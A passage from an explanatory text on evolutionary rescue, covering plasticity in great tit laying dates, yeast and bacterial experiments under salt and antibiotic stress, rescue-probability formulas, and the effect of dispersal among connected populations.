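Plasticity may require energy or bodily machinery that an animal could otherwise use to reproduce. Chevin and colleagues distinguish the resources an animal needs to be able to respond from those it uses in each response, such as the energy needed to change a breeding date. Either requirement can reduce r_max. If the reduction grows steeply enough with b, the critical rate is highest at an intermediate level of plasticity.

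Extra plasticity would have to reduce r_max a lot to cancel its own benefit, because the critical rate depends on the square root of r_max. If B is 1, increasing b from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the shift that must come from evolution, and r_max would have to fall by three quarters to cancel that. Chevin and colleagues cite a review suggesting that plasticity may commonly reduce fitness, but only weakly. Small reductions matter more for a population that is barely growing, since they could make it shrink even in a stable environment.

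The limits of plasticity are probably the greater danger for a population that depends on it to survive continuing change. Biquet (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, warns that plasticity may reach its limits in new environmental conditions. The formula assumes that every degree has the same effect, but Chevin and colleagues expect many responses to level off in extreme environments, because traits such as body size and metabolic rate cannot change indefinitely. A response that has worked well in every observed spring may therefore fail in a warmer one, which weakens the reassuring estimate for the Wytham birds.

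Uneven warming can also wipe out a population that would survive the same total change at a steady pace. Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, compared steady, accelerating and decelerating change over 5,000 generations, with the same total change in each case. Populations were more likely to go extinct when the change accelerated or decelerated, unless they had strong plasticity or plenty of genetic variance. Both kinds of uneven change included a period much faster than the average. In the accelerating case, the environment was changing at twice its average rate by the end.

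Decelerating change was the most dangerous in this comparison, because the fastest period came at the start. When Greenspoon and Spencer instead gave all three cases the same maximum speed, decelerating change was the least dangerous. Their model assumed that plasticity never levels off, so it may underestimate how many populations would die out.

### Unreliable cues

Plasticity helps only if the cue predicts the conditions individuals will face. Suppose the optimum fluctuates from year to year around a fixed average, and B is 1. The table shows the average squared distance from the optimum, scaled so that it equals 1 without plasticity.

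| Correlation between cue and conditions | No plasticity | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.60 |

A full response is better than a partial one when the cue is good. If the correlation is 0.5, however, a full response is no better than no response, because individuals often adjust to conditions that never arrive. In this example, the best value of b equals the correlation.

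In *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016) studied a sudden shift in average conditions that also changes how reliable the cue is. In their model, the individuals closest to the new optimum are those that respond most strongly to the environment, so selection quickly makes the population more plastic, which brings the average trait close to the new optimum. But the population then also responds more strongly to ordinary fluctuations, and keeps overshooting if the cue is unreliable. Rescue required cue reliability above a critical level, and less reliable cues increased the risk of extinction both soon after the shift and later. The model covers traits that are fixed during development, so its results may not carry over exactly to laying date, which a female can change every year.

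### Telling plastic from heritable change

The clearest test of whether warm springs have caused a population to evolve earlier laying is to raise its offspring under the old conditions. If it has evolved, the offspring will still lay earlier than the original population did at the same cool temperatures, but if the change was only plastic, they will return to the old dates. An AI agent that changes its tactics without changing what its copies inherit is also showing plasticity.

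Raising one generation under the old conditions may not be enough to show that earlier laying is genetic. Greenspoon and Spencer point out that parents can pass on effects of their own environment without any genetic change, for example through antibodies. If the earlier laying persists in grandchildren whose parents also grew up under the old conditions, such effects become a less likely explanation.

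Researchers can rarely compare wild birds with their ancestors in this way, so they use indirect evidence. Vedder and colleagues compared how much females shifted their laying dates with temperature during their lifetimes with how much laying dates differed between females that had experienced warmer or cooler springs on average. If the population had also evolved to lay earlier as the climate warmed, the differences between females should have been larger than plasticity alone would produce. They were slightly smaller, at 4.3 days per degree compared with 5.0 within females, so plasticity could account for almost all of the pattern.

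Breeding experiments can show whether a trait has heritable variation. *Genomic selection on breeding time in a wild bird population* describes laboratory lines of great tits that researchers bred for extreme laying dates, choosing the parents by their DNA. *Early birds of the future*, from the Netherlands Institute of Ecology (NIOO-KNAW), reports a 2023 study in which Lindner, Ramakers and colleagues compared early and late genotypes in the wild. The two groups differed in their traits but not in their fitness. Laying date was therefore heritable, but the early genotypes had no measurable advantage that would have made them spread.

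## Yeast in salt: sudden stress and the chance of rescue

Extinction is partly a matter of chance, so, as Chevin and Bridle point out, biologists need many replicate populations to estimate its probability. Biologists can't warm hundreds of woods and count how many great tit populations die out, but they can run such experiments with yeast, because large populations fit into small containers and reproduce within hours.

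### An experiment with lethal salt

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez ran the first experimental test of evolutionary rescue theory in 2009. They used a robot to transfer hundreds of populations of baker's yeast abruptly into salt concentrations that normally kill it. They used populations of different starting sizes and estimated how common salt-resistant cells were before the transfer.

Some populations declined to extinction, while others declined and then recovered, in some cases within 25 generations. Rescue was very unlikely for populations that started below a threshold size, and a larger share recovered above it.

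Bell notes in his later review that the yeast already contained rare resistant types, which helps explain the threshold. If one cell in 100,000 is resistant, for example, a population of 1,000 cells has a 1% chance of containing at least one resistant cell. A population of 100,000 has a 63% chance, and a population of a million will almost certainly contain several.

The experiment therefore tested rescue from standing variation. In 2010, Samani and Bell tested adaptation from new mutations by starting each yeast population from a single genotype, so any resistance had to arise during the experiment. They raised the salt concentration over time, then measured growth at a concentration that almost completely stopped the ancestor from growing. According to Bell, larger populations grew faster there because they had produced more mutations and mutations with larger effects.

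### Why numbers follow a U-shaped curve

Gomulkiewicz and Holt had predicted this pattern of decline and recovery in 1995. The total population follows a U-shaped curve because it is the sum of a dying type and a growing one. It falls while the old type loses more individuals each generation than the rescuing type gains, and rises once the gains exceed the losses.

Suppose that a population of a million (N0) shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per generation (r). One individual carries a mutation that lets its descendants grow at a rate of 0.05 (s). After t generations, a simple estimate of the total is

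N = N0 × e^(−rt) + e^(st)

This total reaches its lowest point after about 97 generations, with about 190 individuals left.

Gomulkiewicz and Holt judged whether a population would survive by comparing the time it takes to fall to a critical size, below which it is in danger of extinction, with the time natural selection takes to reverse the decline. If the critical size in this example is 1,000, the population falls below it at about generation 70 and rises above it again after generation 138. During that time, a bad season could wipe the population out, individuals might struggle to find mates, and a second intervention would have fewer survivors to remove.

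The equation also treats the first mutant as certain to leave a growing line of descendants, though it could die before reproducing.

### The probability of rescue by a new mutation

Now suppose that no individual is resistant when the environment changes. Three quantities determine the chance that a new mutation rescues the population.

The first is the number of births before extinction. If each generation is 10% smaller than the last, a population of a million will produce 900,000 offspring, then 810,000, and so on, for a total of 9 million. For slow declines, the total is close to N0 / r, which here gives 10 million.

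The second is u, the chance that a birth produces a rescuing mutation. If u is one in ten million, the population should produce about one rescuing mutant during its decline.

The third is the chance of establishment, meaning that the mutant's descendants become numerous enough that chance deaths no longer threaten them. Suppose that each mutant leaves 1 + s offspring on average, with the number varying at random. If p is the chance that a mutant's line survives, the line dies out only if the line of every offspring does, so

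1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, the solution is approximately p = 2s. A mutant with a growth rate of 0.05 therefore has about a 10% chance of establishing (the exact solution is 9.4%), even though it is well adapted to the new conditions.

Multiplying the three quantities gives the expected number of established lines, 2 × N0 × u × s / r. Because these lines arise independently, the chance of having none is e raised to minus that number. The probability of rescue is therefore

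P = 1 − exp(−2 × N0 × u × s / r)

The table keeps u at one in ten million and s at 0.05.

| Starting population | Decline rate (r) | Expected established lines | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

When rescue is unlikely, a population ten times as large has nearly ten times the chance of it. Dividing the population doesn't change the overall chance in this model. If each of ten separate populations of a million has about a 10% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one recovers is 63%, the same as for one population of 10 million.

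Most opportunities for rescue come early. With a decline rate of 0.1, half of all births occur in the first seven generations. *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, a simulation study by Barfield and Holt, similarly found that most extinctions happened soon after the change and that persistence depended on rapid adaptation. It also found that knowing a population's genetic variance at the time of the change improved predictions of its fate, but considerable uncertainty remained.

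The approximation 2s works only for slow-growing mutants. For one that doubles every generation, it gives an impossible 200% chance of establishment. Orr and Unckless suggest replacing it with 1 − e^(−2s) in such cases, which gives 86%. The exact chance is about 80%.

### Adding standing variation

If the population already contains k copies of the rescuing variant, each copy has its own chance of establishment. The total probability becomes

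P = 1 − exp(−2s × (k + N0 × u / r))

In the example with a million individuals, an average of one new rescuing mutation arises during the decline. A single copy present at the start therefore contributes as much as all the new mutations, and it raises the chance of rescue from 10% to 18%.

Standing variation contributes more to rescue than new mutation does when the variant's starting frequency is greater than u / r, the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. Orr and Unckless tested this rule in simulations of 10,000 individuals with a decline rate of 0.0033 and a mutation rate of one in a million. The rule gives a threshold of about three copies of the variant, and the simulations agreed closely.

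The expected number of existing copies depends on how much the variant reduces fitness before the environment changes. If selection removes copies as fast as mutation creates them, their frequency is u divided by that reduction. A variant that reduces fitness by 2% would then have an average of five copies in a million individuals. With exactly five copies, the chance of rescue is 45%. Across many such populations, the average chance would be lower, because some populations would have no copies and the extra copies in others would not fully make up for that.

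A real population may contain many variants that cope to different degrees. *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the period after a disaster when selection among existing variants is strong and new mutations are negligible. In its model, each variant's share of the population changes at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its growth rate and the population's average. The fastest-growing variant will therefore take over, whether or not its growth rate is high enough to save the population.

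### Correcting the low point

The earlier estimate of 190 individuals is too low for populations that recover. Orr and Unckless correct it by accounting for how often a mutant line dies out by chance.

If 1,000 populations each start with one mutant, the simple equation gives an average of 20 mutants per population by generation 60, or 20,000 in all. But about 900 populations have lost their mutant line by then, so nearly all of the 20,000 mutants are in the other 100, which have about 200 each.

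The surviving lines are larger because they usually had a lucky start, with more offspring than expected in the first few generations. The biologist John Maynard Smith had already shown how to allow for this by dividing the expected number of mutants by their chance of establishment:

N = N0 × e^(−rt) + e^(st) / (2s)

In the example, this multiplies the mutant line by ten. The low point is then about 880 individuals, after 81 generations.

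| Generation | Old type | Rescuing type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18,316 | 74 | 18,390 |
| 60 | 2,479 | 201 | 2,680 |
| 81 | 304 | 574 | 878 |
| 100 | 45 | 1,484 | 1,530 |
| 150 | Fewer than 1 | 18,080 | 18,081 |
| 230 | Fewer than 1 | 987,158 | 987,158 |

When the population is at its smallest, about two thirds of it carries the rescuing mutation. In general, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants at that moment is r / s, where r is the rate at which non-mutants decline and s is the rate at which mutants grow. With r = 0.005 and s = 0.015, the ratio is 0.33. Orr and Unckless found 0.32 in simulations that started with 10,000 individuals and one mutant.

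If the population in the example has to wait for a new mutation instead, it reaches its lowest size, about 670 individuals, after 84 generations. The difference is small because a mutation is much less likely to appear late, so most populations that recover had one early.

Individual recoveries vary widely around these averages. Orr and Unckless draw on earlier theory in which the size of a surviving mutant line roughly follows an exponential distribution. At generation 81, the average is 574 mutants, but about one rescued population in ten would have fewer than 60.

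The correction doesn't make rescue more likely, since nine out of ten populations that start with a single mutant still lose that mutant's lineage. But it matters when judging from a population's current size whether it is recovering. A population of 880 could be at the low point of a successful rescue, or it could have no mutants left and still be declining.

### Testing size, variation and mutation

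Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) tested the effect of population size in bacteria. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, they exposed small and large cultures of the bacterium to streptomycin, an antibiotic. After 86 hours, 3 of 47 small populations and 25 of 48 large ones had survived.

The large cultures had 7.5 times the volume of the small ones. If they also had 7.5 times as many cells, the survival rate of the small cultures implies that about 19 large ones should have survived, and 25 did. With one more surviving small culture, the prediction would have been 23. The experiment supports an effect of population size, but three surviving small cultures are too few to test whether the formula describes the exact relationship correctly.

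Ramsayer and colleagues also found that populations made from several bacterial clones evolved resistance more often than populations founded by one clone. Variation had a similar effect in flour beetles. When researchers switched the beetles from wheat to corn, populations from a single strain died out, while populations from several strains often recovered.

Other experiments varied the mutation rate. Bell describes work with *E. coli* in which two strains with high mutation rates could survive doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime that always killed an ordinary strain. In an earlier experiment with an antimicrobial peptide, however, almost all populations survived whatever their mutation rate. Both results are consistent with the formula, because once rescue is nearly certain, more mutations can hardly make it more likely.

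Bell also suggests that population size is the main reason bacteria often evolve resistance to antibiotics, while vaccine resistance is rare. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks pathogens while they are few, but doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after symptoms appear, when the bacteria are already abundant.

### Harsher stress leaves fewer ways out

In the table of rescue probabilities, doubling the decline rate halved the chance of rescue, with the mutant's growth rate held at 0.05. A harsher environment would probably harm the mutant too. In the example, the mutant's growth rate is 0.15 higher than the old type's. If this difference stays the same while the old type's decline rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the mutant's growth rate falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and it can no longer rescue the population.

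Stress also affects how many mutations could rescue a population. Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, use Fisher's geometric model, in which fitness falls with distance from the best combination of traits and mutations move individuals in random directions. The further stress leaves a population from that optimum, the fewer mutations can restore positive growth.

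A version with one trait shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the highest possible fitness is 1.5 and mutations typically shift the trait by a fifth of the fitness function's width. If the stress lowers the population's fitness to 0.9, about 29% of mutations would raise their carriers' fitness above 1. At a fitness of 0.6, only about 1.2% would. The more stressed population also produces one sixth as many births before it dies out. Together, these effects reduce the expected number of rescuing mutations by a factor of about 150, compared with a factor of six if u stayed constant.

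Wahl and Campos then limit the number of different mutations that can occur. For example, resistance to a toxin may require one of a handful of changes to a particular protein. If a population can produce only 50 different mutations and each has a 1% chance of being a rescuer, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is a rescuer. In that case, even an enormous population will keep producing the same useless mutations. Wahl and Campos found that this limit always lowers the average probability of rescue, but by less when many mutations are available.

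A stronger dose doesn't always reduce survival. In Ramsayer and colleagues' experiment on culture size, survival differed little among the four streptomycin doses. This may be because all four doses were lethal to ordinary cells, while resistant cells could tolerate even the highest.

### Crowding can help or hurt

As a population shrinks, each survivor may have more food or space. Bell argues that this makes recovery more likely than in a population whose growth rate is constant. But competition also removes individuals that could have survived the new conditions. He notes that theoretical results conflict, perhaps because models represent crowding in different ways.

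The effect of crowding on a population's decline depends on what a model holds constant. Suppose a model sets the decline at 10% per generation. If that figure includes losses from crowding, the decline will slow as numbers fall. If it excludes them, crowding will make the initial decline faster than 10%.

Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues used the second approach in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*. They simulated populations of 20 or 100 individuals, with and without competition, after a sudden change that reduced average fitness to about 0.65. In their equation, competition among 100 individuals reduces fitness further, to about 0.46, so the next generation has about 46 individuals instead of 65. With 20 individuals, competition reduces the next generation only from about 13 to 12.

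Large populations therefore lose part of their usual advantage. Nordstrom and colleagues found that competition increased extinction most in large and initially well-adapted populations, which were relatively safe in earlier models. The additional extinctions came soon after the change, because crowded populations declined faster and reached smaller sizes.

### Inbreeding and lost variation

Populations in the simulations also lose genetic variation. In a small population, some variants vanish because, by chance, no parent passes them on. This removes about 5% of the genetic variance per generation at an effective size of 10, compared with 0.5% at an effective size of 100. Relatives also mate more often, so their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant.

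Low fitness then shrinks the population further, which speeds up both inbreeding and the loss of variation. Conservation biologists call this feedback an extinction vortex. Nordstrom and colleagues found it in the simulated populations that died out, where harmful variants sometimes replaced helpful ones entirely. Populations that recovered also lost variation, partly because selection had removed the less useful variants.

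A population's history can affect its chances in the same way. In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues exposed flour beetle populations to a challenging environment. More than 20% of the populations that had gone through a bottleneck, a period of very low numbers, died out, while none of the others did. Population size before the change is therefore an incomplete measure of the risk, because a population can regain its numbers much faster than its genetic variation.

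*Surviving environmental change*, however, considers variants that are already common before conditions worsen and argues that extinction risk can sometimes rise with population size. Chance can make a slightly harmful variant common in a small population, while selection keeps it rare in a large one. If survival later depends on that variant, most of the small population may already carry it. This is not evolutionary rescue by the usual definition, which requires the variant to be rare or absent when the environment changes.

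## Bacteria under a rising antibiotic dose: gradual and abrupt deterioration

Bell and Gonzalez exposed their yeast to a lethal salt concentration all at once. In a 2013 paper in *Nature*, Lindsey, Gallie, Taylor and Kerr tested whether a population is more likely to survive the same final stress if it arrives slowly. They raised the dose of the antibiotic rifampicin given to *E. coli* populations to the same final level at three different speeds. The sudden treatment had 801 populations, the moderate one 270 and the gradual one 184.

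According to Bell, very few populations survived the sudden treatment, most survived the gradual one, and survival under the moderate one fell in between. A large group of populations is useful when survivors are rare. If 1% survive, a group of 801 leaves about eight to study, while a group of 184 leaves about two.

Rifampicin blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, and resistance often comes from mutations in the genes for that enzyme. The few survivors of the sudden treatment each had a single-letter mutation in one of these genes. Survivors of the gradual treatment usually had two or more mutations. Earlier mutations spread because they protected cells against low doses, and later ones extended that protection to higher doses.

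### Stepping stones

Lindsey and colleagues then rebuilt the double mutants' genotypes, along with versions that had each mutation alone or neither. The effect of one mutation depended strongly on whether the other was present, which geneticists call epistasis. As a result, the most resistant genotype could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones.

An invented example shows why a sudden jump closes this route. The table gives the average number of surviving offspring per cell.

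| Genotype | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| First mutation only | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Second mutation only | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both mutations | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Suppose that each mutation occurs once in 100 million births and that the population produces a billion cells per generation. About ten of those cells will have the first mutation, but the chance that any of them acquires both at once is one in ten million. If the dose jumps straight to the high level, the population will almost certainly die out.

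If the dose stays low for a while, cells with the first mutation take over and restore the population to a billion. The next billion births produce about ten cells with both mutations before the dose rises further. The order of the mutations also matters, because the second is useless on its own.

More mutations are also useful at low doses. *CRISPR/Cas9 recombineering‐mediated deep mutational scanning of essential genes in Escherichia coli* (2020) tested *E. coli* with many different mutations at three doses of rifampicin. Every mutation that gave resistance at 50 or 100 micrograms per millilitre also did so at 10, but some mutations gave resistance only at 10. A sudden jump to 50 would kill cells with one of those mutations before they could acquire another.

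Sexual species can build up resistance by combining partial resistance from different parents. In an experiment Bell describes, researchers exposed ryegrass to stressful but sublethal doses of the herbicide glyphosate and crossed the survivors. After three or four rounds, a third of the offspring survived the recommended field dose. An attempt to select for glyphosate resistance in thale cress, which almost always fertilises itself, failed even though the researchers used chemicals to create extra mutations.

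### More births before the collapse

Slow deterioration would help even if a single mutation were enough, because the population stays large for longer and produces more mutants. *Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) studies this effect on its own, using a model in which one mutation is enough to survive the final conditions, so any advantage of slow change can't come from stepping stones.

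The original type's maximum division rate falls over time along an S-shaped curve:

maximum division rate = 1 / (1 + (t / θ)^n)

The rate starts at 1 and falls to one half at time θ, the midpoint of the deterioration. The exponent n sets how steep the decline is, from gradual when n is small to a sudden switch when n is infinite.

Crowding slows division further. Cells divide at their maximum rate times (1 − N / K), where N is the current population and K is the largest population the food supply could support. They die at a constant rate of 0.1. The original type can therefore sustain itself only while its maximum division rate is above 0.1.

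With K at 1,000 and θ at 1,000 time units, the steepness strongly affects how long that lasts. The birth counts in the table are approximate and assume that population size keeps pace with the decline.

| Steepness (n) | Time from the midpoint until the original type can no longer sustain itself | Births in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 552 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 246 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 116 | 6,000 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

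Each cell division is another chance for a rescuing mutation. After a sudden increase in dose, the original type stops dividing, so only a mutant that already exists can save the population.

### Competitive release

Mutants that appear late in the decline are also more likely to establish. One reason is competitive release, in which a resistant type grows faster once its susceptible competitors have gone. Marrec and Bitbol's "generalist" mutant shows this clearly because the deterioration doesn't affect it directly. Its maximum division rate is always 0.5, but its actual rate rises as fewer cells of the original type are left to use up the food.

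| Original type's maximum division rate | Original type's settled population | Mutant's real division rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 900 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the mutant divides half as fast as it dies, so its lineage shrinks. In the last row, the same mutant divides five times as fast as it dies.

A second type, the "specialist", becomes better suited to the conditions as they deteriorate, so a specialist that appears late faces weaker competition and divides faster.

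For a mutant that appears at time t₀, the chance of establishment is

p(t₀) = 1 / (1 + d × ∫ e^(L(t)) dt)

Here d is the death rate, and L(t) is the mutant's death rate minus its division rate, added up from t₀ to t. The integral runs from t₀ onwards. If deaths outpace divisions for a long time, L and the integral become large, and p becomes small. For a generalist with no competitors, L falls by 0.4 per time unit, so the integral is 2.5 and p is 1 / 1.25, or 80%.

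The timing matters most when the change is sudden. A generalist that appears just before the switch has a slightly better than even chance of establishing. That chance falls to about 27% if it appears 10 time units before the switch, and to about 0.2% at 100 time units, because its line will probably die out before the competition disappears.

If a high dose kills every susceptible cell at once, any resistant cells already present can multiply into the empty space, a process called competitive release. Bell notes that some researchers regard this as an ecological expansion rather than evolution by natural selection. In either case, the resistant cells can multiply only if their absolute fitness is above 1.

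### Adding up the chances

A mutant that appears late has a better chance of establishing, but fewer mutants appear late, because fewer cells of the original type are left to produce them. Marrec and Bitbol combine the two effects by multiplying the number of births at each moment, B(t), by the chance that a mutant born then would establish. They add up the results over the whole decline and multiply by u, the chance of a rescuing mutation per birth:

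P = 1 − exp(−u × ∫ B(t) × p(t) dt)

This is the rescue formula from the yeast section, but with birth rates and chances of establishment that vary over time. If u is one in 10,000, generalists have a roughly 70% chance of rescuing the population when n is 5, but only about a 7% chance when the change is sudden.

The probability of rescue depends on population size and mutation rate only through their product, K × u. When the switch is sudden, rescue becomes likely once this product is around 1. When deterioration is slow, much smaller values are enough. Very large populations nearly always survive in both cases.

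The type of mutant matters much less. Specialists are slightly more likely than generalists to rescue a population, except when the change is very abrupt. In that case, the rescuing mutant usually has to arise before the midpoint, when generalists are fitter.

Extra births and the stepping stones provided by intermediate doses probably both contributed to Lindsey and colleagues' result. Survival rates alone can't separate the two, since slower treatments provide more of both. The genotypes are better evidence, because populations that survived the gradual treatments usually had several mutations, including some combinations that only the intermediate doses made reachable. If extra births had been the only reason, these populations could have had the same single mutations as those that survived the sudden treatment, just more often.

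A later experiment found a smaller difference. In *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity* (2022), bacteria faced rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime, up to four times the dose that stops ordinary cells from growing. Three of the first five populations on the steepest schedule died out, so the researchers tested 20 more to check whether this was chance. In total, 8 of 25 died out, compared with none of 19 on gentler schedules. But the steepest schedule also began at the inhibitory dose, while the gentler ones began below it. The high starting dose may therefore explain the extinctions just as well as the speed of the later increases.

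### A fixed endpoint and endless change

In the moving-optimum model, a population can never catch up with the optimum, but most of the bacteria under a slowly rising dose ended up safe. The two results are consistent because the dose stopped rising, whereas the classic models assume a constantly changing environment, as Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue*.

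The worked example from the section on warming climates shows the difference. The critical rate there is 0.06 standard deviations per generation, and the population shrinks whenever its lag is above 5. Suppose the optimum moves by 8 standard deviations in total and then stops.

| How the optimum moves | Greatest lag | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 8 | Falls to about two millionths of its size |
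| 0.12 per generation, for 67 generations | 5.5 | Falls to about 40% of its size, then recovers |
| 0.06 per generation, for 133 generations | 4.0 | Never shrinks |

The middle population survives even though the optimum moves at twice the critical rate, because the optimum stops moving soon after the lag passes 5. The lag then halves about every 58 generations, and the population ends up as well adapted as it was at the start.

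When the antibiotic dose stops rising at a fixed level, the bacteria need only one type that can grow at that level, and they stay safe unless the dose rises again. If the environment kept changing endlessly, the population would have to keep evolving to survive.

We therefore can't determine a critical rate from an experiment like Lindsey and colleagues'. With a higher final dose, fewer populations might have survived at every speed, and at a high enough dose no available mutation would have been sufficient.

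### Earlier exposure to mild stress

If gradual change helps by letting populations adapt to mild stress first, a period of mild stress should also help them survive a later jump in stress. Gonzalez and Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change depends upon the history of stress*, tested this in hundreds of populations of two yeast species. They grew the populations at various sublethal salt concentrations for about a hundred generations, then moved them to 150 grams per litre, which is lethal to the ancestors.

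Baker's yeast populations that had previously been exposed to more salt survived the jump more often, while those of its wild relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus* survived less often. Bell tentatively attributes the difference to baker's yeast's much higher initial salt tolerance. The same concentration may have been a mild stress for baker's yeast but a severe one for the wild yeast, leaving the wild yeast with fewer cells or less variation when the jump came.

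Earlier exposure can also help through plasticity. Bell describes lines of the green alga *Chlamydomonas* that had evolved in salty conditions. These lines survived an abrupt move into water with up to 20 grams of salt per litre, while their ancestors failed at much lower concentrations. After a period at a low concentration, however, the ancestors also survived at 20 grams per litre, and the evolved lines survived at up to about 40. A gradual increase can therefore keep a population alive before any gene has changed. The evolved lines' advantage was at least partly genetic, since offspring from crosses with the ancestor retained some of it.

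Mild stress offers less protection against a different kind of stress. *Chlamydomonas* populations that had already been rescued once were more likely to die out under a new type of stress than populations from benign conditions. Yeast that had survived starvation were more likely to die out immediately after a new stress began, but those that survived the first exposure were more likely to be rescued later. Bell interprets this as a weaker plastic response and a stronger evolutionary one.

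Gradual deterioration also helps less when it is interrupted. Researchers slowly raised the temperature for populations of viruses that infect bacteria, but returned some populations to their original conditions from time to time. Rescue was less common in the populations that had these breaks. One likely reason is that mutations that help in the heat are a disadvantage without it, so selection removes some of them during each break.

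### When slow change does not help

The speed of deterioration makes little difference if variants that can rescue a population are already plentiful. In bacteria exposed to rifampicin, raising the dose slowly improved survival when few immigrants arrived from unexposed populations, but when many arrived, every population survived however fast the dose rose.

Slow change can reduce the chance of rescue by keeping competitors alive. In some models of connected habitats, rescue is more likely when the whole habitat deteriorates quickly than when it deteriorates gradually, particularly if migration is high and competition is strong. During gradual deterioration, healthy migrants from places that are still good keep crowding out the mutants in places that have already turned bad. Fast deterioration removes these competitors, an effect called competitive release, but this helps only if resistant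 mutants exist early enough to benefit from the empty space.

A sudden dose doesn't guarantee extinction either. *Simple birth-death-mutation models predict some—but not all—aspects of the experimental evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2026) describes *E. coli* evolving resistance after a single step up to a constant dose of rifampicin, ciprofloxacin or streptomycin. The researchers started each culture with two strains that grew equally well, one of them fluorescent. The final mix of colours helped them tell whether the resistant population had come from one mutant or several. The cultures were growing steadily when they added the drug, so there was a supply of cells that could mutate.

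Populations that survive an abrupt change may also differ from those that survive a slow one. When researchers limited the phosphate available to *Chlamydomonas*, fast change favoured fewer mutations with larger effects than slower change did. But a single large mutation isn't necessarily better in the end. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, the gradual treatment allowed highly resistant double mutants to evolve.

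Abrupt change can also favour mutators, strains with an unusually high mutation rate. In simulations from *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* (2025), mutators never took over in a constant environment, but they sometimes did so by rescuing a population under stress. Mutators that were present before the change accounted for a larger share of rescues when the environment changed faster. Mutators that arose only during the change showed no such trend. A fast change could therefore leave fewer survivors, but those survivors could produce new mutations faster when the next drug arrives.

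To prevent rescue, Marrec and Bitbol recommend changing the environment as fast as possible and not raising antibiotic doses gradually. This advice is sound if the population is too small to already contain a resistant mutant, or if the dose is high enough to kill any it does contain. Otherwise, a high dose removes the susceptible cells and leaves their resources to the resistant ones. Bell calls this the dosage dilemma, and cites a 2011 analysis by Read and colleagues in which the best dose was sometimes low and sometimes high, but never intermediate.

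## Connected yeast populations: how dispersal affects rescue

Most wild species live in metapopulations, which are sets of local populations with some individuals moving between them. A migrant can bring resistance to a population that has none, but a stream of unadapted migrants can hold back a population that is starting to adapt. In a 2011 study in *Science*, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested whether linked yeast populations survive rising salt better than isolated ones.

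### A species' range on a plastic plate

Each plate had 96 small wells, and the central 60 each held one yeast population. The abstract of *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment* (Gonzalez and Bell, 2011) describes a gradient from no salt at the "western" end of the plate to high salt at the "eastern" end, like a species' range that gets harsher towards one edge. Each population started with genetically identical cells, so resistance had to come from new mutations.

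Salt levels stayed constant on some plates and rose slowly or quickly on others. Cells stayed in their own well, dispersed locally or dispersed across the whole plate. Each of the nine combinations of salt treatment and dispersal had four plates, for a total of 36 plates and 2,160 populations. According to McGill University, a robot worked around the clock for several months to handle them.

Bell reports in his later review that rescue at the edge of the range was about twice as frequent with dispersal as without it, although only 5% of each population dispersed per growth cycle. Slow deterioration also helped. Gonzalez and Bell were surprised by how often the most stressed populations adapted. Chevin and Bridle note that populations at the edge of a range tend to be small. Small populations produce few mutations of their own.

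Migrants from slightly less salty wells probably made up for this. The plates had a range of salt levels side by side, so yeast could adapt in a moderately salty well, spread to a saltier one and adapt further there, much as bacteria can adapt in steps when an antibiotic dose rises slowly.

The researchers then moved the populations abruptly to a lethal salt concentration. Populations that had already experienced deterioration survived more often, but accounts of the effect of dispersal differ. Gonzalez and Bell report in their abstract that connected ranges with a history of change were more likely to recover, while Bell states in a review that dispersal had little effect at this stage. The evidence that dispersal helps is therefore stronger for the gradual part of the experiment than for the final jump.

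### What migrants can contribute

Dispersal aids rescue most directly by carrying resistant types to places that lack them. *Limited evolutionary rescue* identifies this spread of new beneficial variants through a species' range as the main reason dispersal matters for rescue. If ten isolated populations each have a 10% chance of producing a resistant line, on average only one recovers. If that population sends out migrants, its descendants can take over the other nine sites. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to their neighbours, much as AI agents could exchange working solutions.

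Migrants can also keep a failing population going until a resistant type appears. A site where the average individual leaves 0.9 surviving offspring will empty without migrants. If 1,000 arrive each generation, the population settles at 10,000, where it loses 1,000 individuals per generation. Ecologists call such a site a sink, and the healthy site that supplies it a source. Mutations still arise in the sink, and one of them may allow its population to sustain itself.

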